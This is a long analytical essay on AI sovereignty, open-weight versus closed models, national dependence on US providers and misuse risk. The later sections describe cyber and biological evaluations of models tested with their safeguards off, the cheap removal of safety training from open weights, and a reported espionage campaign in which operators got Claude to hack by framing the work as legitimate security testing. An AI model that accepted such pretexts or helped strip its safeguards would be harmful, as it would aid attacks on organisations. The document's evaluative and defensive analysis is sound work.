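Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud shows how broad the term "sovereign AI" can be. The project has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it. CNAS counts it as sovereign AI because the government backs it and the machines are in the country. The Oxford researchers might well not count it, because they ask who controls the machines.

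The index is therefore a better measure of effort than of dependence. It counts a small language dataset and a national supercomputer as one entry each. It also leaves out contracts that only buy access to foreign AI, where much of the dependence lies. The widely quoted figure that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is weak for a different reason, which is that it comes from data the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025. None of these figures gives a country's cut-off share.

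### What losing access would cost Britain

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the UK Cabinet Office had asked the business department for an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would affect the country. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a software company's account of that report, the assessment covers the cost to British firms of waiting even a few weeks for a new model that competitors elsewhere are already using. It also covers whether foreigners with the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone patched them. The assessment was due within weeks, but the government doesn't appear to have published a result.

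The published figures estimate the gains from AI. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to UK output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The government now expects a gain of £120 billion by 2030. Stan's *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026) attributes an earlier £400 billion figure to a report that Google commissioned.

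None of these estimates measures the cost of a cut-off. A gain of £38 billion a year is about £3 billion a month, but Britain would lose all of that only if every AI service stopped. In June, people could fall back on older Claude models or switch to another company's. The cost could also exceed the gain, because a firm that has dismissed the staff who did a job can't quickly go back to doing it without AI.

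A good estimate would have to account for how quickly firms can switch and whether their competitors lose access too. The June shutdown is a poor guide to competitive losses because American firms lost the same models on the same night. A cut-off that spared American firms would put British firms at a disadvantage they didn't face in June.

### The G7 and the GPS precedent

Five days after the order, leaders discussed AI at the G7 summit in France. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist" and sought an alternative. He also warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *World Leaders Want American AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also worried that countries were building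 public services on American AI with no assurance that it would stay available. Mitchell mistakenly calls the shutdown a service outage, but the leaders were worried that a government had the power to cause one.

British advisers and politicians reached similar conclusions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, warned that Britain's partners could end its access on a whim unless it made realistic plans to build critical capabilities of its own, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Neither the committee nor the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, asked Britain to build everything itself. In a letter, the council asked the government to map the country's AI infrastructure and decide where dependence was acceptable, according to Koopman's *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value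 AI customer'* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski compare these reactions to the history of satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to lead Europe to create Galileo, China to develop BeiDou and Russia to restore its older system, GLONASS. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

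The comparison with Galileo is good evidence about allies' motives. Europeans paid for Galileo despite a long alliance with Washington, so American promises may not stop allies from building their own AI either. The comparison is a weaker guide to what they should build. Galileo had to match a service that changed slowly, and it still didn't offer its first services until 2016. An AI programme that took as long would produce a model many generations out of date. A country with enough chips can also keep and run a copy of an open-weight model, an option that didn't exist with GPS.

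GPS also gave its operator fewer means of control. The operator broadcasts a signal without learning who receives it, while the provider of a hosted model can read what people send. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. But those companies earn money abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby against a cut-off. GPS is free, so no company stood to lose subscriptions if the United States denied it to foreigners.

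### Six ways to limit the damage

Woodward and Rogoyski advise most countries against trying to build frontier models. They recommend six cheaper measures: access guarantees, domestic control over running models, an open-weight fallback, pooled regional capacity, training and keeping skilled people, and basic cybersecurity. Their cost figures are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

An access guarantee would commit the United States to published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if it broke the deal. In return, an ally could spend little money but give up a good deal of freedom in foreign policy. The UAE, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Britain's failure to get an exemption in June shows that an ally without an agreement can count on little. Even a signed agreement might not hold in a crisis, though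 it would be safer if breaking it hurt the United States too. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) therefore urges Britain to build national strengths and alliances that give it leverage.

A guarantee also has to be workable. Even if Washington had exempted Britons in June, Anthropic couldn't have reliably distinguished them from other foreigners. The second Mythos letter avoided this problem by naming the approved organizations. A guarantee that named particular hospitals and agencies would therefore be more useful than one for all British citizens.

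Domestic machines for running models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They would let the Leeds hospital continue producing summaries after a foreign provider stopped service, and would keep patients' notes in the country. But at that price they would serve only government and critical infrastructure, leaving most businesses on foreign services. They would also fail if a foreign cloud company kept control of the software that manages them (the control plane). Britain is spending more than this minimum, and has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030.

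Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to prepare a fallback by using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model as well. They stress storing the weights locally and regularly testing the switch, since another company's download site or hosted service could close too. Running a model costs money even though the weights may be free. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. A stored copy keeps working whatever foreign governments decide, but it falls further behind newer models each month. China could withhold the next version, and there were reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models.

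Small countries can afford more computing power if they pool their money. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Together these would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single site where SpaceX's AI division already runs about 550,000. The European sites will still use imported chips, and industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The Oxford researchers propose that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea form a consortium to build advanced models, modeled on the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. The partners would have to agree in advance on who gets to use the machines in an emergency, or each could end up needing the others' consent.

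Testing models and training people to run them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Without these people, a country could own good weights and chips and still be unable to use them safely. The plan would most obviously fail if the experts emigrated after their training. But Woodward and Rogoyski also cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so other countries may find it easier to keep their experts.

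Basic cybersecurity, such as patching software and protecting passwords, is useful even if access to foreign models is never cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent this way on critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. Basic cybersecurity can't restore a lost service, but it leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit while defenders are without the best tools.

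The case for all six measures is based on one shutdown, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. If the June order proves to be an exception, or if open-weight models catch up with closed ones, a government will have paid for some protection it didn't need. The cheaper measures would still be worthwhile, because a provider can also fail or leave a market for commercial reasons.

### Apertus and A.X K1

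Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch. CNAS ranks it below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned version translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton has a use for a model it can run without sending documents to a foreign company. But the comparison doesn't show that Switzerland needed to train its own model, because Ticino's fine-tuning may account for the advantage, and the canton could also have fine-tuned Llama Scout, which has open weights.

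South Korea's A.X K1 is larger, with 519 billion weights. With government support, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips could do the same computing in about a day. The model reduces South Korea's reliance on foreign developers but not on Nvidia. It is designed for Korean language and culture, and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially.

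### The case against national models

Even people who worry about dependence often think a national frontier model would be a waste of money. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* describes an editorial in *The Economist* arguing that no country can realistically build one. The editorial recommends building data centres and keeping "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models". The British minister Lord Leong similarly favours resilience over total self-reliance in his letter *L Leong to B Kidron re AI Debate*.

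This objection is strong against attempts to match OpenAI or Anthropic, and Woodward and Rogoyski also reject such attempts. It is weaker against small models built for a specific task. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch to sort search results by relevance. They used only a few chips for most of the work, and the model was competitive with similar ones built on other developers' open weights. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if outsiders can reproduce its weights from public data, code and settings. A national version of Llama would not meet this standard, but a country that only wants to keep a service running doesn't need a model that does.

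For the many projects in between, a government should compare its proposed model with the best free one after fine-tuning both for the same task. If the national model is no better, the government needs another reason to pay for it, such as training engineers or knowing exactly what data went into it.

Another objection is that sovereign AI can give a country's own government the four levers. Officials who ran the main national chatbot could read citizens' questions, close critics' accounts or change the model's answers about the opposition. Voters and courts may be able to restrain these officials, whereas they have little power over a company abroad. But a government can also arrest people for what they type, which a foreign company can't do by itself.

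Publishing the weights removes some of this danger. A Korean newspaper that distrusted a government service could run A.X K1 itself or pay another company to run it, and officials would then have no automatic access to the newspaper's questions. The newspaper would still get any bias the developers had trained into the model.

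## Measurements of who gains control from open weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't switch off that copy, read what its user types or replace it with a new version. Both sides of the 2026 debate over open weights accept this. Anthropic, whose Claude models are all closed, considers this a danger because nobody can withdraw released weights. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a provider's power to revoke access comes from its API contract, so it has only ever covered the provider's own customers.

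This freedom is useful only to people who can run the copy or find a company to run it for them. Researchers have measured only part of each group.

### The memory and money a copy needs

A machine can run a model at a reasonable speed only if it holds all the weights in memory. At 4 bits per weight, a common setting for compressed models, each weight takes up half a byte. A model with 120 billion weights therefore needs about 60 GB and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights:

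2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB, and 1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5

The model needs at least 18 such chips. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 TB. That size raises the minimum to 20 chips. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, which increases as conversations get longer or more people use the machine. That is presumably one reason Moonshot recommends 64 chips.

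Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights have to stay in memory because the model may use any of them for the next token.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's smallest early Llama | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
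| Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | A PC with a 24 GB graphics card |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | A cluster of data-centre chips |

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that a powerful graphics card for home use cost $1,599 in 2023 and about $3,400 by August 2026. The Macs cost $10,000 each in January, when Willison noted that a pair of them had run earlier Kimi K2 models. Based on memory alone, four of them could hold Kimi K3, at a total cost of $40,000.

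Few individuals would save money by buying the Macs. Moonshot's own service generated about 33 tokens a second at launch and charged $15 per million tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Running it day and night would cost about $43 a day for the output. At that rate, the Macs would take about two and a half years to pay for themselves, even if they were as fast as the service and used no electricity. An organization does better if many people share its machines, because the machines are idle less often.

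### People who run their own models

Many people who run models at home have reasons other than cost. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

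Members wanted privacy and a model that wouldn't change or disappear. Some wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship by closed models, and others enjoyed experimenting. The main deterrents were a confusing set of tools that took a long time to learn, and the better performance of closed models in areas such as languages other than English. The study is good evidence of why enthusiasts value control, but not of how many ordinary users would want it. Its data end just after the release of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that first brought open weights close to the best closed ones.

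Most home users rely on other people's software too. Lee, Li and Widder studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it. The researchers examined the 7,681 sets of changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, and identified the contributors' employers where they could.

Individuals without company backing wrote about 65% of the changes in the early quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as the project's core team and companies that make chips or models wrote a larger share. The program now supports 17 kinds of hardware, but contributors have worked most on support for Nvidia's, with roughly 800 sets of changes compared with 420 for Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for downloading open models.

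Lee, Li and Widder conclude that running models locally spreads participation while control moves to chip makers, the download site and the core maintainers. That seems right for control over the direction of future development, but this control is weaker than a provider's. If Hugging Face neglected llama.cpp, existing copies would keep working and other programmers could continue the project from its public code. The share of individuals may also have fallen only because companies joined them, and counts of changes measure effort rather than influence.

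### Many hosts, few developers

People who can't run a large model can pay a host to run it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this market in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and routes requests among them. They combined samples of customers' requests with the hosts' price lists and their own tests of speed and compatibility.

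AI Ping listed 29 hosts, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Older models stayed in use after their developers released new ones. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, still had customers after Alibaba had released several successors. A closed model, by contrast, becomes unavailable when its provider retires it.

Hosts running the same weights differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors, so a customer's software could fail when the customer switched hosts. Hosts can also alter a model without telling anyone. Prices varied less than speed. Compared with going directly to the developer, choosing among hosts cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster. The researchers work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing requests among hosts helps, and they did not check whether the replies were equally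 good.

Demand for the models was much more concentrated than the supply of hosts. The five most popular of 16 groups of models received 87.4% of the requests counted, and the top two, both from DeepSeek, received 57.3%. The sample comes from one Chinese service, so shares elsewhere may be quite different. But it shows that a market can have many hosts while one developer shapes most of the answers users get.

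### The share of AI use that runs on open weights

Nobody appears to have published a figure that divides all AI use among closed models, open models on other companies' services, and self-hosting. The best-known usage data, from the gateway OpenRouter, cover only hosted use and changed a lot within a year.

| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, mid-2025 | About 20% | About 80% |
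| OpenRouter tokens, late 2025 | Nearly a third | The rest |
| OpenRouter tokens, week of 20 July 2026 | Up to 77% | At least 23% |
| Developers adding AI to their apps who use them, May 2026 | 79% | 71% |
| Share of those users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23% of tokens on OpenRouter, down from 64% in January 2025, 18 months earlier. The other 77% includes closed models from smaller companies as well as open models. The four companies' share fell even though their weekly tokens rose almost fortyfold over that period, because the total rose more than a hundredfold.

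Press figures for open models' share of AI use in 2025 appear to conflict. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives them 20% of tokens, while Mozilla says they power roughly a third of AI use. Both cite Mozilla's 2026 report. The 20% figure matches a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models had the 80% share that Brookings cited. Business Standard (2026) dates the one-third figure to late 2025. Neither figure describes the market after Kimi K3.

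OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), they are mainly developers who want to be able to switch, and they don't include large firms with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT directly. The table omits the more than a billion people who use the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, so closed models' share of all AI use is almost certainly much higher than 23%.

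Counting tokens favours cheap models that process a lot of input. Business Standard reported that open models lead OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, found that customers tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for low-cost, high-volume work. Average prices in the mid-2025 data were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, even a 77% share of tokens would give open models only about 29% of revenue. Mozilla put their actual revenue share at 4%.

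SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports developer figures from a survey of 1,494 people. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones. Developers who used open models complained mainly about deploying and maintaining them and about infrastructure costs, and few complained about performance. Among professional developers who used closed models, 73% in large companies had them in production, against 54% in small businesses. For open models, the share rose only from 53% in small businesses to 57% in large companies.

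SlashData takes this as a sign that better tools would help more than bigger budgets. Another explanation, from Taboga, is that banks and hospitals want a supplier they can hold liable, which they don't get with a downloaded model. A large firm may therefore choose a provider partly for its contractual obligations, even though the same contract gives the provider means of control. But price can matter more. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

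Self-hosting is the hardest to count because nobody monitors it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track.

### How much worse the open models are

A fallback model protects users only if it is good enough for their work. Mozilla puts the performance gap between open and closed models at 3%, but the gap varies widely between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on long computing jobs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. A company could probably switch its email summaries to an open model without anyone noticing, but its overnight coding agent might start failing if it made the same switch.

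Kimi K3 narrowed the gap after Mozilla's survey. At its launch on 16 July, it ranked third on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, though Kimi K3 was less than half as fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place a few days later. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the July ranking is a poor measure of the gap in December.

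Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 only on its own service, and within days it ran short of computing power and had to pause new subscriptions. Kimi K3 was in practice still a closed model, so customers Moonshot turned away couldn't get it from anyone else. After Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, OpenRouter soon offered the model from seven hosts. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, so the extra hosts improved access more than they lowered the price.

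### The dispute of July and August 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed some American officials, who reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined, leaving Anthropic the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

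The signatories argue that open weights spread control by letting customers keep their data and run a model wherever they like, so no provider can lock them in. They say competition also extends beyond developers to cloud companies, chip makers and applications. If advanced AI is available only through a few closed models, they argue, each provider becomes a single point of failure. They concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace.

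Many signatories would profit if the letter achieved its aims. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge to host them. Google and OpenAI make most of their AI money from closed models, so their support is harder to explain by self-interest. But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't ask any company to publish its weights.

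Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement on Anthropic's website, that the company had never called for a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

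Amodei wrote in an August exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker that AI tends to concentrate power for structural reasons. He said open weights help somewhat but mostly "shift the concentration" to whoever has the most computing power, which he expects to be roughly the leading AI companies, perhaps along with hardware makers.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 site has about 550,000 chips. At Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips per copy, a site of that size could run about 8,600 copies of Kimi K3, while a university with 64 chips could run one. Both would have the same weights, but SpaceX could put thousands of times as many agents to work on a problem.

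Supporters of open weights can reply that chip owners have to compete with each other. Taboga notes that no single company could set the price of running DeepSeek R1, because a host that charged much more than the cost of renting chips would lose customers to another. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* extends this argument to closed models and compares open weights to generic medicines. He argues that if the leading providers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would switch, especially for less demanding work. This applies Taylor's argument about free exit to AI hosts. It requires that hosts have spare chips and don't agree among themselves on prices or rules, but it doesn't require ordinary users to own chips.

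Having many hosts reduces the risk of a cut-off, because a user with 23 possible hosts is much harder to shut out than a user with one, even if all 23 are large companies. But competition between hosts doesn't give the university any more chips, so it does little to address Amodei's worry about who can do the most with AI. The signatories' argument should therefore carry more weight for someone who mainly fears losing access, and Amodei's for someone who mainly fears that one company will outpace everyone else.

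Stock prices after the Kimi K3 launch fit the idea that the gains go to companies that sell more than a model. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in two other Chinese developers of open models fell, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but own cloud services and popular apps, fell by about 1%. But companies were reporting earnings, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again, so Taboga doesn't attribute the falls to the release.

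Amodei also argues that fair rules can decentralize power by limiting what leading companies do. He says Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller competitors. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls this regulatory capture. According to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks thinks a testing agency would create long queues for model approval. Anthropic's income depends on closed models, so its chief executive has as much of an interest in the outcome as Nvidia does.

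### The layers below and above the model

Before this dispute, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had objected more broadly that openness alone does not change the layers a model depends on, such as chips and data centres. In Lee, Howison and colleagues' summary of the argument, even the most open release doesn't democratize research and development, because this work still requires computing on the scale of a data centre. Widder also worked on the llama.cpp study, which extends the argument to home computers.

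Composer, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, supports both sides of this argument. Moonshot can't switch Composer off, but Cursor relied on Moonshot's weights and SpaceX's chips to make it. Open weights let more people use and adapt the models that a few companies have made, but those companies still decide which models to make next.

Krikorian thinks the *harness*, the software layer above the model that determines what the model can read, remember and do, is becoming more important. He compares its users to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software. A firm could run open weights on its own servers and still find it hard to leave a supplier whose harness stores years of notes from the firm's agents. He advises developers to use open harnesses, keep those notes in portable formats and have a second model ready. But a firm chooses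 its own harness, so it can avoid this problem by planning ahead.

### What developers and governments can take back

Having the weights of one model doesn't guarantee access to the weights of later ones. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private, and Alibaba began to offer some models only through its API. Alderson described these as signs that open weights were disappearing. The trend has since become less clear. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Alibaba had published a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights by September. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks.

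Brand and Lambert write that Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence, while leading Chinese developers have added licence conditions for companies that run their models as a service.

| Model | Condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | A hosting business with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot |
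| GLM-5.2 | Almost none (the permissive MIT licence) |
| GLM-5.3 | A hosting business with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months must pass Z.ai's security review |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement, and some uses are forbidden |

The revenue limits for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 include a host's affiliates, a term Z.ai's licence doesn't define. GLM-5.3's new clause doesn't affect a hospital that runs the model for its own doctors, because the hospital isn't a hosting business. The clause does cover the largest cloud companies, and Z.ai decides, within reason, what its review involves. Moonshot's much lower limit also covers many smaller hosts. These clauses weaken the argument that rival hosts protect users, because the companies with the most spare chips need permission. The clauses don't apply to GLM-5.2, which anyone can still host under its original licence.

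Governments could restrict the supply of open weights. In July, China's commerce ministry talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits could cover both open and closed models, but they might apply only to future models or never take effect, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

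*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. The United States has mainly restricted what government bodies can buy. Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek's products from government systems in 2025. Taboga argues that such rules should treat DeepSeek's own service differently from its weights running on a trusted domestic server, since the server sends nothing to DeepSeek. A local copy can still have biases or hidden flaws, so he would test the weights separately.

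In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee compares China's open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it cost billions of dollars. The report calls the release of the models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The comparison fits future versions better than the copies American firms already have, because Beijing can't switch those copies off.

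Washington can also limit future Chinese models by restricting access to chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that a US rule issued in November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Chinese developers who couldn't legally buy American chips had rented them abroad. If the rule works, it will slow the release of the open models that many people outside China use as a fallback.

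A ban on using the models would do harm in another way, by forcing a law-abiding hospital to shut down its copy of GLM-5.2 even though the weights still worked, while a criminal would probably keep running his.

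## Tests of the misuse risk that provider control is meant to limit

The main argument for leaving the four levers with providers is that some users are dangerous. A provider can close the accounts of fraudsters as well as law firms, and the logs that worry privacy advocates help it find hackers. Publishing a model's weights ends users' dependence on the provider but also removes these protections against misuse.

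Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes the alternative, in which a developer offers "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a model instead of distributing it, so that people keep the safe uses while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from modifying the model to escape the restrictions. Anyone who has the weights can modify them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

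The value of this protection depends on what a model can do for an attacker. Most of the public measurements concern hacking.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

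The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model starts with a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, stage by stage. The last stage is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

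The institutes also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
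| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The gap in code execution is too large to be due to chance. The completed attacks are weaker evidence because there were only ten attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 10% of the time. The network was also easy to attack, with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its builders had deliberately included. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone directs it to and gets it into the network.

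The closed models ran with their safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't get the closed models in that state. A criminal who uses one has to get past its filters and may lose the account. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore probably overstates how much more useful the closed models would be to a real attacker, but the institutes didn't measure by how much.

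### How long the closed models' lead lasts

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks, which require a long chain of correct steps. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew.

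AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports the newest result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department put under export controls in June. Five months later, anyone with enough chips could run a model about as good at attacking those three networks.

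Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The closed models had also advanced. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, again with their safeguards off. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route in.

AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have some months to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this evidence, provider control delays the spread of hacking ability but doesn't prevent it. The delay most helps organizations that have access to the closed models and enough staff to fix the flaws they find.

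Price also matters. AISI compared the cost of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one, both solved every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. An attacker who only needed simple tasks done could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

### Tests for biological misuse

Biology is harder to test, because nobody can put a model in a simulated epidemic and count the steps it completes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, probing by experts, and *uplift trials*. One automated test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about practical laboratory know-how. It is easy to repeat, but answering questions is very different from helping somebody through weeks of failed experiments. An uplift trial comes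 closer to measuring that help, because it compares the performance of people who have access to a model with that of people who don't. Testers often keep their methods secret to avoid helping attackers, but this also stops other scientists from checking the results.

OpenAI ran the most relevant public test of an open-weight model on its own gpt-oss, before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web, and separately trained it for hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below the "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased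 the biological capabilities available.

This design is more demanding than testing a model as released, because it estimates what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. AISI didn't do this kind of tuning in its July comparison and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated the open models. But OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and the findings helped it decide to do so. The findings are also weak evidence about the much stronger open-weight models of late 2026.

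### What provider control has caught and missed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got Claude to do this work by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

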